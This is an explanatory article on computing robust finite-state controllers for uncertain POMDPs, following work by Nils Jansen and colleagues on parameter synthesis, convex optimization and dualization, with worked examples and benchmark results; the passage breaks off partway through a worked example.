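# Nils Jansen and Colleagues on Robust Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs

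## What is a robust controller for an uncertain POMDP?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world governed by chance and sees only part of its state. Researchers in robotics, operations research and artificial intelligence use POMDPs to compute controllers, which are rules that determine the agent's next action from what it has observed so far. An ordinary POMDP specifies each probability exactly, while an uncertain POMDP lets each probability lie anywhere in a given range. A robust controller meets its requirement for every choice of probabilities within those ranges.

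Nils Jansen, a computer scientist who works between formal methods and artificial intelligence, has studied this problem with several co-authors. He wrote his doctoral thesis at RWTH Aachen University on finding bugs in probabilistic systems, spent a little over a year at the University of Texas at Austin, and moved to Radboud University in Nijmegen in 2017. According to Ruhr University Bochum, he has held its chair of Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods since November 2023. He has also been a professor at Radboud since September 2025, according to the university's *Nils Jansen appointed Professor of Safe and Dependable Artificial Intelligence*. The central paper on robust controllers, *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2020), defined the problem and gave an algorithm for it. Murat Cubuktepe, then at Austin, was first author, with Jansen, Sebastian Junges, Ahmadreza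 Marandi, Marnix Suilen and Ufuk Topcu as co-authors. The paper appeared in the 2021 proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

In *Intelligent and Dependable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansen (2023) gave the motive for robust controllers, writing that under strict safety requirements, "decisions must be verifiably robust against uncertainty." He used the example of a delivery drone in an interview for Radboud University's *Using data to make the world safer*. Past wind data are not reliable enough to keep the drone from hitting a building, so his group would "precompute the worst thing that could happen" and choose an action accordingly. In his slides for *AI Safety via Formal Verification*, Jansen (2020) called this a "restricted view" of AI safety. He asked how to get safe decisions from neural-network controllers, how to operate without fully observing the system's state, and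 how to allow for imperfect sensors.

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a stated requirement. As Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) state in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, the guarantee applies to the model and not the actual system. If the model contains a wrong probability, the drone may crash even though the proof is correct. Replacing each doubtful number with a range is a way to include the builder's uncertainty in the model.

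### From the Markov decision process to the uncertain POMDP

The simplest model in this family is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set S of states with an initial state s₀, a finite set A of actions, a transition function P and a reward function R. When the agent takes action a in state s, it collects the reward R(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). A policy is a rule for picking actions. In an MDP the agent always sees the current state, which simplifies the problem. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, for many objectives, some optimal policy is a table with one action per state, and linear programming can find it in polynomial time.

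A POMDP adds a finite set Z of observations and a function O that assigns an observation to each state. Several states may share an observation, in which case the agent cannot tell them apart from that observation alone. Noisy sensors can also be modeled this way, and Cubuktepe and colleagues do so by enlarging the state space until each state has a single, certain observation. The agent has to act on its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far. The best action may depend on the whole history, but no machine can store a history of unlimited length.

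A finite-state controller has a finite set N of memory states and two functions. The action mapping γ(n, z) gives a probability distribution over actions when the memory state is n and the observation is z. The memory update η(n, z, a) gives a distribution over the next memory state after the agent takes action a. A controller with a single memory state is memoryless, meaning it acts on the current observation alone.

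Chance within a known model is different from ignorance of the model itself. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with a car. If the same force is applied to the car repeatedly, it will not reach exactly the same speed each time. This is chance, or aleatoric uncertainty, and transition probabilities describe it well. If the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, that is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. Weighing the car would reduce this ignorance but would not remove the chance variation in speed. Someone who knew how likely each mass was could put a probability distribution on it. Without that knowledge, Badings and colleagues argue, there is no logical ground for a distribution, and the evidence supports only a range.

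An uncertain POMDP therefore has an interval in place of each transition probability. The uncertainty set, written U here, contains every transition function P whose values lie in the intervals and add up to 1 for each state and action. The requirement that they add up to 1 can rule out part of an interval. Badings and colleagues give an example in which an action leads to one state with a probability in [0.5, 0.8] and to another with a probability in [0.2, 0.4]. The first probability must be at least 0.6, because the second can be at most 0.4.

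Such intervals often come from data. An engineer counts how often each outcome occurred and uses a statistical inequality to add an error margin, so that the interval contains the true probability with a chosen level of confidence. In other cases, no single probability would be accurate. For example, Cubuktepe and colleagues mention a system that advises human operators on steering a spacecraft, where operators differ in how readily they respond.

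The literature imagines an opponent, called nature, that always picks the probabilities from U that are worst for the agent. The models here assume rectangularity, which means that nature's choice for one state and action does not limit its choice for another. Suilen and colleagues show how easily a model can break this assumption. If the probability of some outcome under action b must always be twice that of an outcome under action a, nature's choice for one action constrains its choice for the other. For uncertain MDPs, where the agent sees everything, Badings and colleagues report that problems of reaching a goal or earning an expected reward can be solved in polynomial time when the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular, but are NP-hard when it is not rectangular.

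### The problem

The specification is the requirement that the controller must meet. Cubuktepe and colleagues write it as φ = E≥κ(◊G), which means that the expected total reward the agent collects before reaching a set G of goal states must be at least κ. They require that the agent eventually reach G under every policy. A bound on the probability of reaching a particular goal is a special case. If G contains both the good and the bad endings of a run, and a good ending earns a reward of 1 and a bad one earns nothing, the expected reward equals the probability of a good ending. For costs, the specification sets an upper bound instead.

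Write M for the uncertain POMDP and M[P] for the ordinary POMDP that results from fixing one transition function P in U. The task is then to find a finite-state controller σ for which the following holds:

∃ σ ∀ P ∈ U : M[P] satisfies φ under σ.

A single controller σ must satisfy the specification for every allowed choice of probabilities P, since a separate controller for each P would be useless to someone who does not know P. In numerical terms, the robust value of σ is its lowest expected reward across all allowed P, and σ solves the problem if this value is at least κ. In Cubuktepe and colleagues' formulation, P stays fixed for the whole run, while other papers allow it to change at every step.

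They add the restriction, standard in this field, that nature may not remove a transition. The lower bound of each interval must be strictly above 0, unless both bounds are 0 and the transition never exists. An interval such as [0.01, 0.3] is therefore allowed, but [0, 0.3] is not. Without this restriction, an agent that must repeat an attempt until it succeeds might never get through. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average, which is a hundred for p = 0.01, but for p = 0 it never succeeds. The restriction lets nature change how likely a path is but not whether it exists, so the intervals cannot model a door that may or may not be bricked up.

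### Two small examples

Suppose an agent can attempt a manoeuvre whose probability of success p lies somewhere in [0.50, 0.95]. Success is worth 10 and failure 4. A safe alternative is worth 8 for certain. The manoeuvre has the expected value

10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p.

A planner who assumes p = 0.95 computes an expected reward of 9.7 for the manoeuvre and attempts it. In the worst case, p = 0.50, the manoeuvre gives 7, so the robust choice is the safe action, which gives 8. If the specification requires an expected reward of at least 7.5, only the safe action meets it for every p in the interval. A planner who assumes the midpoint, p = 0.725, computes 8.35 and also attempts the manoeuvre, though it is the worse option whenever p is below two thirds.

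If p is actually 0.95, the cautious agent gives up 1.7 for robustness. With better data, it can avoid this loss. If further trials narrow the interval to [0.70, 0.95], the worst case of the manoeuvre rises to 8.2 and the manoeuvre becomes the robust choice.

The manoeuvre involves uncertain probabilities but no hidden state. In the reverse case, every probability is known exactly, but an agent comes to two junctions that look the same. It must turn left at the first and right at the second, and a wrong turn ends the run. A memoryless controller must use the same rule at both junctions because it receives the same observation. If it turns left with probability p, it passes the first junction with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so the run succeeds with probability p(1 − p). This is at most 1/4, at p = 1/2. A memoryless controller that doesn't randomize always fails.

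With two memory states, the controller is certain to succeed. In state n₁ it goes left and switches to n₂, and in n₂ it goes right. Randomizing can sometimes replace memory. Badings and colleagues give a POMDP in which an agent that cannot tell two states apart still reaches its goal with probability 1 by choosing between two actions at random, because it can keep trying. At the junctions a single mistake is final, so random choice without memory succeeds with probability of only 1/4.

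The repair also shows how Cubuktepe and colleagues handle memory in general. They combine each state of the world with each memory state, so the second junction with memory n₂ becomes its own state, which the controller can distinguish from the first junction with memory n₁. A memoryless controller for this larger model is equivalent to a controller with memory for the original. The model grows polynomially with the number of memory states.

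### Why the problem is hard

Finding an optimal policy for a POMDP with no limit on the length of a run is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance, even when all the probabilities are known. Uncertain POMDPs are at least as hard, because an ordinary POMDP is an uncertain POMDP whose intervals are single points. In 2023 Badings and colleagues knew of no other complexity results for uncertain POMDPs. In *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) proved that solving uncertain POMDPs is equivalent to solving two-player partially observable stochastic games when nature chooses the probabilities anew at each step. It follows that no algorithm can always decide whether the agent can reach a goal with at least a given probability, even if nature sees everything and only the agent's view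 is restricted.

Bounding the controller's memory makes the problem decidable but still hard. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) proved that finding the best randomized memoryless controller is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems that are not expected to have one. They proved this even for a blind controller, which receives no observations and draws its action from the same distribution at every step.

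Their proof starts from a problem known to be NP-hard, which is to decide whether a graph in which every node has three neighbours contains j nodes with no links between them. They build an MDP with one state and one action per node, in which action k always leads to state k. Taking action k in state i incurs a cost only if i and k are the same node or neighbours. If a blind controller draws action i with probability πᵢ, its expected discounted cost is, apart from a constant, the sum of πᵢπₖ over all such pairs. When the controller spreads its probability evenly over j unlinked nodes, only the pairs with i = k contribute, so the sum is j × (1/j)² = 1/j. By a theorem from 1965, the sum can't be lower than 1 divided by the size of the largest unlinked set. A controller with a sum of 1/j or less therefore exists exactly when the graph contains j unlinked nodes, so finding the best blind controller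 also solves the graph problem.

Giving up randomization would not help much, since the deterministic memoryless problem is NP-complete, and the junctions show what would be lost. Checking a given controller is still manageable. Suilen (2026), in *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, points out that a POMDP combined with a finite-state controller is an ordinary Markov chain, which has no choices left in it and has a single well-defined value. Finding a good controller is the hard part. In his 2020 slides, Jansen described randomized controllers with finite memory as "not optimal in general, but sufficient for many applications", and he and his co-authors settled for them. Once the number of memory states is fixed, the unknowns are the probabilities in γ and η, a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1.

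## How does choosing a controller become a problem of choosing parameters?

Researchers in formal methods had already built tools for a different purpose that can also find the numbers in a finite-state controller. Circuit designers often don't know the failure rates of their gates, so they write the rates as variables and ask which values keep the circuit reliable. The resulting model is a parametric Markov chain, in which transition probabilities are expressions such as x or 1 − x. Finding values that satisfy a specification is called parameter synthesis. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022) recall in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* that a reviewer of their first paper on the topic called it "a fun problem that is unlikely to ever result in practical advancements". By 2022 the tools could analyse models with millions of states and thousands of parameters.

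### The product of a POMDP and its controller's memory

The link to POMDPs comes from Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, which appeared at the 2018 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They start from an ordinary POMDP and build its product with the controller's memory, in which each state is a pair ⟨s, n⟩ of a world state and a memory state. With z as the observation in s, the probability of moving from ⟨s, n⟩ to ⟨s′, n′⟩ is

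Σₐ P(s, a, s′) · γ(n, z)(a) · η(n, z, a)(n′).

The model gives the transition probabilities P. The controller's action probabilities γ and memory updates η have yet to be chosen, so each becomes a parameter. Suppose action a₁ leads from s₁ to s₂ with probability 0.6. If the controller picks a₁ with probability p and then keeps its memory state with probability q, the action contributes 0.6pq to the probability of moving from s₁ to s₂ with the same memory state. For p = q = 0.5, this is 0.15.

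For each observation and memory state, every action except one has a parameter. The remaining action gets whatever probability the others leave, so the probabilities sum to 1. States with the same observation share their parameters because the controller can't tell them apart.

Junges and colleagues proved that filling in the parameters yields exactly the Markov chains that the POMDP can produce under a controller with k memory states. A set of parameter values therefore satisfies the specification if and only if the corresponding controller does.

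In the junction example, a memoryless controller has one parameter p, the probability of turning left, and its chance of success is

f(p) = p(1 − p).

If the junctions looked different, they would have separate parameters p and r, and p(1 − r) would reach 1 at p = 1 and r = 0. Sharing the parameter creates a trade-off, because a larger p helps at the first junction and hurts at the second. The slope of f is 1 − 2p, so f reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. If the specification requires a success probability of at least 0.2, every p between about 0.28 and 0.72 meets it. If it requires 0.3, no p does. Junges and colleagues call a set of controllers that all meet the specification permissive. Such a set allows for some error in the controller's own probabilities, but not in the model of the world.

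With two memory states, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of turning left in n₁ and n₂, and let q be the probability of switching from n₁ to n₂ after the first left turn. The chance of success becomes

p₁[(1 − q)(1 − p₁) + q(1 − p₂)].

For q = 0 this reduces to the memoryless formula, and for p₁ = q = 1 and p₂ = 0 it equals 1, so the best controller lies on the edge of the parameter space. Synthesis tools usually exclude the edge, since a parameter of exactly 0 or 1 deletes a transition, and require every value to lie between some small ε and 1 − ε. Here that lowers the probability of success only slightly, to about 0.99997 for ε = 0.00001. Junges and colleagues proved that if any controller with k memory states satisfies a specification of the form "reach the goal with probability above λ while avoiding bad states", then so does one that gives every action a positive probability.

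The translation also works in reverse. If each transition probability in a parametric Markov chain is either a constant or has the form p or 1 − p, where p is a parameter, the chain corresponds to a POMDP with the same number of states and one observation per parameter. Controller synthesis and parameter synthesis are therefore equally hard. According to Jansen and colleagues, with "at least" and "at most" thresholds the problem is exactly as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several variables has a real root. For Markov chains with a fixed number of parameters, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from having many parameters.

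POMDPs produce many parameters. The count grows with the number of observations, the number of actions and the square of the number of memory states. In a grid model with 17 states, Junges and colleagues needed 3 parameters for a controller without memory, and 15, 63 and 255 for controllers with two, four and eight memory states. Writing out the success probability as a formula, as for the junctions, soon becomes impractical. For a network-scheduling model with 2,729 states, the formula for a memoryless controller had about a million terms.

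Searching for good parameter values worked better. On the same network model, parameter synthesis took 43 seconds to find a memoryless controller with an expected cost of at most 10, while two dedicated POMDP solvers produced no result within half an hour. However, the dedicated solvers were applied to a harder problem, finding the best controller with unlimited memory. Adding memory slowed the search. In the grid model, particle swarm optimization, which samples many parameter values and moves the samples towards the better ones, found a nearly optimal controller with two memory states in about 7 seconds. With four memory states it ran out of time, although every controller with two memory states can also be written as one with four.

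### What the designer chooses and what nature chooses

The designer chooses the parameters described so far and needs only one set of values that works. An uncertain probability in an uncertain POMDP looks like another parameter, but the controller has to work for every value in its interval. Suppose a correct left turn at the first junction takes the agent to the second with probability u, somewhere in [0.8, 0.9]. The memoryless agent then succeeds with probability u·p(1 − p). The designer's best choice is p = 1/2, the worst case is u = 0.8, and the robust value is 0.2. Treating u as another parameter to choose would give u = 0.9 and a value of 0.225, which no memoryless controller can guarantee.

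The designer's parameters also differ from nature's choices in that states that look alike share the same parameters. Under rectangularity, nature's choices are separate for each state and action, which makes them much easier to handle on their own. An uncertain POMDP has both kinds of unknowns, and the optimization methods that Jansen and his co-authors first developed covered only the designer's parameters.

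### Three convex methods for parametric models

Parameter synthesis becomes an optimization problem once each state has a variable for the probability of success from that state. For the memoryless agent at the junctions, the equations are x₁ = p·x₂ and x₂ = 1 − p, and the aim is to make x₁ large. The first equation multiplies two unknowns, which makes the problem nonconvex, so a solver may stop at a point that no small change improves even if a better one exists elsewhere. In a convex problem, any such point is the best overall, and solvers find it efficiently.

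In *Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2017) used geometric programs. These allow only sums of products with positive coefficients, such as 3xy + 2x², and become convex when logarithms replace the variables. The expression 1 − p contains a minus sign, so the researchers replaced it with a second variable p̄ and required p + p̄ ≤ 1. They minimized a sum of terms such as 1/p and 1/p̄, which shrinks as the variables grow, so minimizing it raises p + p̄ to exactly 1. After finding a first valid solution, they solved a series of further geometric programs to search for better ones nearby.

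On a model of a data-transmission protocol with 112,646 states and two parameters, this took 479 seconds, while Z3, a general solver for logical and arithmetic constraints, produced no answer within 90 minutes. On a circuit model with 35,122 states, Z3 was faster, at 11 seconds against 106. The more useful result was that a small dice model with up to eight parameters still took under a second to solve, although a POMDP controller requires far more than eight. A tool that computes the full formula ran out of time on the dice model at four parameters.

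The next paper reached thousands. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesis in pMDPs*, applied the convex-concave procedure (CCP), which rewrites each product of unknowns as

yz = ½(y + z)² − ½(y² + z²).

CCP keeps the first term, which is convex, and replaces the second, which is concave, with its tangent at the previous solution (ŷ, ẑ). A tangent to a concave function never lies below it, so the estimate of yz is too high by ½[(y − ŷ)² + (z − ẑ)²], or exact if the solution hasn't changed. If the previous solution was y = z = 0.5 and the new one is y = 0.6 and z = 0.4, the estimate is 0.25 and the true product is 0.24. When the specification limits the probability of a crash, overestimating makes the constraint stricter, so any solution of the convex problem also solves the original.

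The stricter problem may have no solution, particularly when the starting guess is poor. CCP therefore adds to each constraint a penalty variable that measures how far the constraint is violated, and minimizes the sum of the penalties. It then takes new tangents at the solution and repeats. Once all penalties are zero, the parameter values are correct. The procedure can also settle with some penalties still positive, and then it has to restart from another guess.

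Standard CCP software was too slow and sometimes wrong. On an instance with 44 states and 26 parameters, one package took 54 seconds and returned values that violated the specification. Cubuktepe and colleagues added a model checker, a program that computes the exact probabilities of a model with no open parameters. It tests the current values after each round, so the search can stop once those values meet the specification, even if some penalties are still positive. The exact probabilities also replace the solver's own estimates at the start of the next round. Without the model checker's probabilities, every maze instance ran past the 30-minute limit. One of those instances took 30 seconds with them, which is at least 60 times faster. The network models ran about 5 times faster.

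The largest instance this version solved had 21,746 states and 2,420 parameters. It took 210 seconds, and particle swarm optimization failed on it. A network model with 4,545 parameters exceeded the available memory. On a coin-flipping protocol with just two parameters, CCP ran out of time, but particle swarm optimization finished in two minutes.

A journal study compared CCP with a cheaper approximation. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Convex Optimization for Parameter Synthesis in MDPs*, used sequential convex programming (SCP), which replaces the entire product with a linear expression,

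yz ≈ ŷẑ + ŷ(z − ẑ) + ẑ(y − ŷ).

Each round is now a linear program, which solvers handle faster than CCP's quadratic one, but the estimate can be too high or too low. Around ŷ = ẑ = 0.5, it gives 0.25 for 0.6 × 0.4, which is 0.24, and 0.35 for 0.6 × 0.6, which is 0.36. A solution of the linear program may therefore violate the specification. Cubuktepe and colleagues limit how far each round may move from the last and check every candidate with the model checker. They keep a candidate only if its exact value improves on the best so far, and stop when one meets the specification, so the correctness of the result depends only on the model checker.

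Their main case was a satellite that switches between orbits to avoid collisions and gets only occasional observations. For a model with 6,265 states and 231 parameters, SCP took 8 seconds to find a memoryless controller that completes an orbit safely with probability at least 0.5, and CCP took 1,142 seconds. When the threshold was 0.9, SCP found a controller in 14 seconds, and CCP did not find one within the 20-minute limit. SCP solved the largest satellite model, which had 217,561 states and 10,042 parameters, in 370 seconds, while CCP ran out of memory.

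Memory also helped in the satellite problem. At a threshold of 0.95, SCP found no memoryless controller in time. With five memory states, the product had five times as many states (31,325) and eleven times as many parameters, and SCP found a controller in 146 seconds. That controller completed an orbit in 215 steps on average, compared with 402 for the memoryless one, and used about half the fuel.

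SCP can also get stuck where CCP does not. For an Ethernet protocol whose parameters set the random delay before a station resends a packet, CCP took 37 seconds to find a solution that met the strictest limit on expected time, while SCP got stuck at one that missed it. Heck, Spel and colleagues later used gradients instead. In *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability* (2021), they compute how the expected reward changes with each parameter and move the parameters in the direction that improves it. At the junctions, the slope 1 − 2p is 0.4 at p = 0.3, so p should increase. Their method was often at least ten times faster than the earlier convex-optimization and particle-swarm methods.

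### The first method for uncertain POMDPs

Suilen, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization*, brought nature's choices into the optimization problem. Earlier researchers had computed policies for uncertain POMDPs, using sampling or value iteration over beliefs about the hidden state, but according to Suilen and colleagues none had covered temporal logic specifications, which describe required behaviour over time. The new method computes memoryless controllers. For a requirement to reach a target with at least a given probability, it demands in every state s with observation z that

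xₛ ≤ Σₐ γ(z)(a) · Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · xₛ′ for every P in U.

The variable xₛ is then a lower bound on the probability of success from s, whatever nature does. The problem has finitely many variables but infinitely many constraints, one for each allowed P. It is also nonconvex, because each constraint contains the product of an action probability and xₛ′.

CCP deals with the products as before. Suilen and colleagues use the geometry of the uncertainty set to replace the infinitely many constraints with finitely many. The intervals for one state and action, together with the rule that the probabilities add up to 1, describe a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. With the other variables fixed, the right-hand side is a weighted sum of the probabilities in P, so it takes its lowest value at one of the corners. A constraint that holds at every corner therefore holds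 throughout the polytope. The new method has one constraint for each corner, much as the 2018 method had one for each action left in the model for an adversary to choose.

With two possible successor states there are at most two corners. For the intervals [0.5, 0.8] and [0.2, 0.4] from the earlier example, these are the distributions (0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2). If the number of successors n is even and each probability can vary by the same small amount around 1/n, then each corner has half of the probabilities at their upper bound and half at their lower bound, since otherwise they wouldn't add up to 1. The number of corners is the number of ways to choose which half is high: 6 for n = 4, 252 for n = 10 and 184,756 for n = 20. It grows exponentially, nearly doubling with each added successor. Suilen and colleagues expected this to matter little in practice because in typical benchmarks an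 action has only a few possible outcomes.

Their largest test supported that expectation. It modelled an aircraft that must avoid an intruder for 40 seconds, with 175,861 states and 1,905 observations of the intruder's relative altitude and vertical speed. In the version without uncertainty, each observation was correct with probability 0.95. The small interval was [0.90, 0.95] and the large one [0.75, 0.95], so the uncertainty could only make the sensor worse. Either interval raised the number of constraints from 214,448 to about 399,000, less than double. The number was about the same for both because widening an interval moves the corners without adding any.

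Width did affect the solving time, which the following table gives in seconds for four required probabilities of avoiding a collision.

| Required probability | No uncertainty | Small interval | Large interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 40 | 107 |
| 0.93 | 137 | 637 | 1,314 |
| 0.95 | 274 | 1,476 | not met within an hour |
| 0.97 | 340 | not met within an hour | not met within an hour |

Most of the increase in running time came from additional rounds of CCP. At 0.93, the procedure took 22 rounds without uncertainty, 67 with the small interval and 143 with the large one. Each round took about 6 seconds without uncertainty and a little over 9 with either interval. The number of rounds grew more sharply for a small maze with a tight cost limit, from 49 without uncertainty to 2,122 with the large interval. For a network model with 38,719 states, the number of rounds stayed the same, but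 each round took about twice as long or more with the large interval.

CCP searches locally and may settle on a poor solution, so a missing entry in the table doesn't prove that no suitable controller exists. After each round, Suilen and colleagues compute the exact robust value of the current controller, which is feasible because fixing the controller leaves only a Markov chain with intervals. This confirms when a controller meets the threshold but gives no information about controllers the search never reached.

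A controller with memory might also have met the harder thresholds. Suilen and colleagues noted that the product construction could add memory without changing their method, but left this to future work. The 2021 algorithm included the construction and replaced the list of corners with a technique called dualization.

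## How does the 2021 algorithm find a robust controller?

The constraints of the 2020 method multiply the designer's action probabilities, nature's transition probabilities and the unknown values of the next states. The 2021 algorithm separates the designer's choices from nature's. It handles nature's exactly, through duality, and the designer's approximately, through a series of linear programs. Cubuktepe and colleagues first combine the model with the controller's memory, so the algorithm only has to look for a memoryless controller.

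### Separating choices from chance

The algorithm first rewrites the model to separate choices from uncertain outcomes. Each state then either offers two actions, each with one certain successor, or has a single action whose outcome is uncertain. In the manoeuvre example, the agent originally chose between the manoeuvre and the safe action, and the manoeuvre succeeded with probability p. In the rewritten model, choosing the manoeuvre always leads to a new state, and the agent succeeds with probability p from there.

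A state with more than two actions becomes a chain of two-way choices. Suppose a controller picks a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the rewritten model, it picks a with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to a new state, where it picks b with probability 0.6 and c with probability 0.4. Junges and colleagues, who devised this rewriting for ordinary POMDPs, split all states with the same observation in the same way, so the added states give the controller no extra information. The rewriting preserves what memoryless controllers can do but not what controllers with memory can do, so the memory has to be built into the states first. Each action then also specifies the next memory state, so two actions and two memory states give four combined actions, which become three two-way choices.

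Let rₛ be a lower bound on the expected reward from state s. If s offers actions a and b, which lead to states with values r₁ and r₂, and the controller picks a with probability y, the constraint is

rₛ ≤ y · (R(s, a) + r₁) + (1 − y) · (R(s, b) + r₂).

If s has an uncertain outcome, the constraint is

rₛ ≤ R(s) + Σₛ′ P(s, s′) · rₛ′ for every P in U.

The algorithm maximizes the value of the initial state, which must be at least κ. Goal states have value 0, states with the same observation have the same y, and every action has a positive probability. The action states have finitely many constraints, which are nonconvex because they multiply y by r₁ and r₂. The constraints for the uncertain states are linear in the unknown values, but there are infinitely many of them, one for each allowed P.

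These inequalities also show why the agent must always reach a goal state eventually. If two states led only to each other and earned nothing, their constraints would be r₁ ≤ r₂ and r₂ ≤ r₁, which hold whenever r₁ and r₂ are equal, however large they are.

### Replacing infinitely many constraints

For an uncertain state with n possible successors, let u be the list of their probabilities and q the list of their values. The expected value of the next state is qᵀu, the sum of each successor's probability times its value. The constraint holds for every allowed u exactly when it holds for the u that makes qᵀu smallest.

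Suilen and colleagues had already written the allowed distributions as 2n + 2 linear inequalities. Each probability must be at least its lower bound and at most its upper bound, and the probabilities must sum to at least 1 and at most 1. In matrix form this is Cu + g ≥ 0, where C and g contain only known numbers. They used these inequalities to list the corners of the set, whereas duality uses the inequalities directly.

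Give each inequality a weight of at least 0 and collect the weights in a vector μ. Every entry of Cu + g is nonnegative, so μᵀ(Cu + g) is nonnegative too. If the weights also satisfy Cᵀμ = q, then

qᵀu = μᵀCu ≥ −μᵀg.

The right-hand side no longer contains u, so it is a guarantee that holds whatever nature chooses. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the best such guarantee equals the true worst case. The infinitely many constraints therefore hold exactly when some μ satisfies

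r ≤ R − μᵀg, Cᵀμ = q, μ ≥ 0.

The 2021 paper prints the constraint as r ≤ R + μᵀg with Cᵀμ + q = 0, but these signs belong to the opposite problem, finding nature's best case.

In the manoeuvre example, the probability of success u₁ lies in [0.50, 0.95] and the probability of failure u₂ in [0.05, 0.50]. The values are q = (10, 4), and R = 0. Put weight 6 on the inequality u₁ − 0.5 ≥ 0, weight 4 on u₁ + u₂ − 1 ≥ 0, and weight 0 on the rest. Then Cᵀμ = (6 + 4, 4) = (10, 4), as required, and

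−μᵀg = 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 = 7,

which is the worst case computed earlier. The weights amount to a short proof: the agent gets 4 whatever happens, and another 6 with probability at least 0.5. Other weights give weaker guarantees. Weight 10 on u₁ ≥ 0.5 and weight 4 on u₂ ≥ 0.05 also satisfy Cᵀμ = q, but they guarantee only 5.2, because they ignore the rule that the probabilities add up to 1. No valid weights give more than 7. The linear program finds the best weights by itself, since it is trying to make r large.

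The values in q are also unknown, but they appear only in the linear equation Cᵀμ = q, so a solver can find them and the weights together. This depends on the rewriting, because in the original model q would contain products of action probabilities and values, and approximating those products could change which distribution looks worst. Cubuktepe and colleagues therefore state that their dualization is exact only for the rewritten models.

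With 20 successors, the dual form has 42 weights and 21 constraints (apart from μ ≥ 0), whereas the set can have 184,756 corners. The difference is small with four successors, where there are 10 weights and at most 12 corners. Cubuktepe and colleagues' claim in their abstract that the new problem is "exponentially smaller" therefore concerns actions with many possible outcomes.

When each action has only a few outcomes, the gain probably comes more from the next step, which lets the algorithm solve a linear program in each round instead of a quadratic one.

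### Linearizing the designer's choices

The products of action probabilities and values remain. As in the group's SCP method for parametric models, the algorithm replaces each product yz of an action probability and a successor value with its linear approximation around the last solution (ŷ, ẑ), which simplifies to

ŷz + ẑy − ŷẑ.

Subtracting this from yz leaves exactly (y − ŷ)(z − ẑ), so the error is the product of the two changes. If y moves from 0.5 to 0.7 and z from 8 to 9, the true product is 6.3 and the approximation is 4.5 + 5.6 − 4 = 6.1. The error is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is safe here because the approximation underestimates the reward. If z falls to 7 instead, the true product is 4.9 and the approximation is 5.1, so the linear program overestimates the controller's reward.

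For a state with two actions, the full linearized constraint is

rₛ ≤ y · R(s, a) + (1 − y) · R(s, b) + [ŷr₁ + r̂₁y − ŷr̂₁] + [(1 − ŷ)r₂ + r̂₂(1 − y) − (1 − ŷ)r̂₂].

The printed version multiplies each bracket by its action probability a second time, which would bring back the products that this step removes. In the correct sum, the total error is (y − ŷ) times the difference between the change in r₁ and the change in r₂. The errors from the two successors therefore cancel if r₁ and r₂ change by the same amount.

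### Penalties, trust regions and the robust check

The algorithm adapts a method that Mao, Szmuk and colleagues developed in *Successive Convexification* (2018) to plan the paths of vehicles such as quadrotor drones. They describe two problems that linearization can cause. In "artificial infeasibility", the linearized problem has no solution although the original has one. In "artificial unboundedness", the solver follows a tangent far beyond the region where it is accurate. In their example, the parabola x₂ = x₁² has its lowest point at x₂ = 0, but its tangent at x₁ = 1, the line x₂ = 2x₁ − 1, has no lowest point.

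Cubuktepe and colleagues handle infeasibility with penalty variables, as in CCP. They add one to each linearized constraint and another to the requirement that the initial value reach κ. The objective becomes the initial value minus τ times the sum of the penalties, with τ = 10,000. In theory, a large enough τ leaves the local optima of the original problem unchanged.

Trust regions limit the size of each step. In a region of size δ, a step can multiply or divide each action probability and each value by at most 1 + δ. The algorithm starts with δ = 1.5, so a probability of 0.2 can move anywhere between 0.08 and 0.5. Because the limits are ratios, a positive probability can shrink but never reach 0.

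Neither device makes the linear program's answer correct, so the algorithm, like the 2020 method, computes the exact robust value of every controller it proposes, using Storm, a program for verifying probabilistic models. For given successor values, the worst distribution assigns every successor its lower bound and gives the remaining probability to the worst successors first. In the manoeuvre example, the lower bounds are 0.50 for success and 0.05 for failure, so the remaining 0.45 all goes to failure, and the value is again 7. Repeating this calculation across all states until the values settle gives the controller's robust value.

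As in the group's other methods, the next round starts from these exact values. The current controller and its exact values always satisfy the linearized reward constraints, because the linearization has no error at that point. The only constraint they may still violate is the threshold κ.

### The loop

Each round compares the robust value of the proposed controller with κ and with the best value so far:

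- If the value is at least κ, the algorithm returns the controller.
- If it is below κ but better than the best so far, the algorithm accepts the controller, multiplies δ by 1.5 and linearizes around the new point.
- Otherwise it rejects the controller, divides δ by 1.5 and solves again around the old point.

The memoryless agent at the two look-alike junctions makes a small test case. As before, a correct left turn takes it to the second junction with a probability in [0.8, 0.9], so its robust value is 0.8 · p(1 − p), where p is the probability of turning left. The highest possible value is 0.2. Let the threshold be 0.194 and the starting point p = 0.3, where the robust value is 0.168. (Cubuktepe and colleagues start with equal probabilities for all actions, which in this example is already the best controller.)

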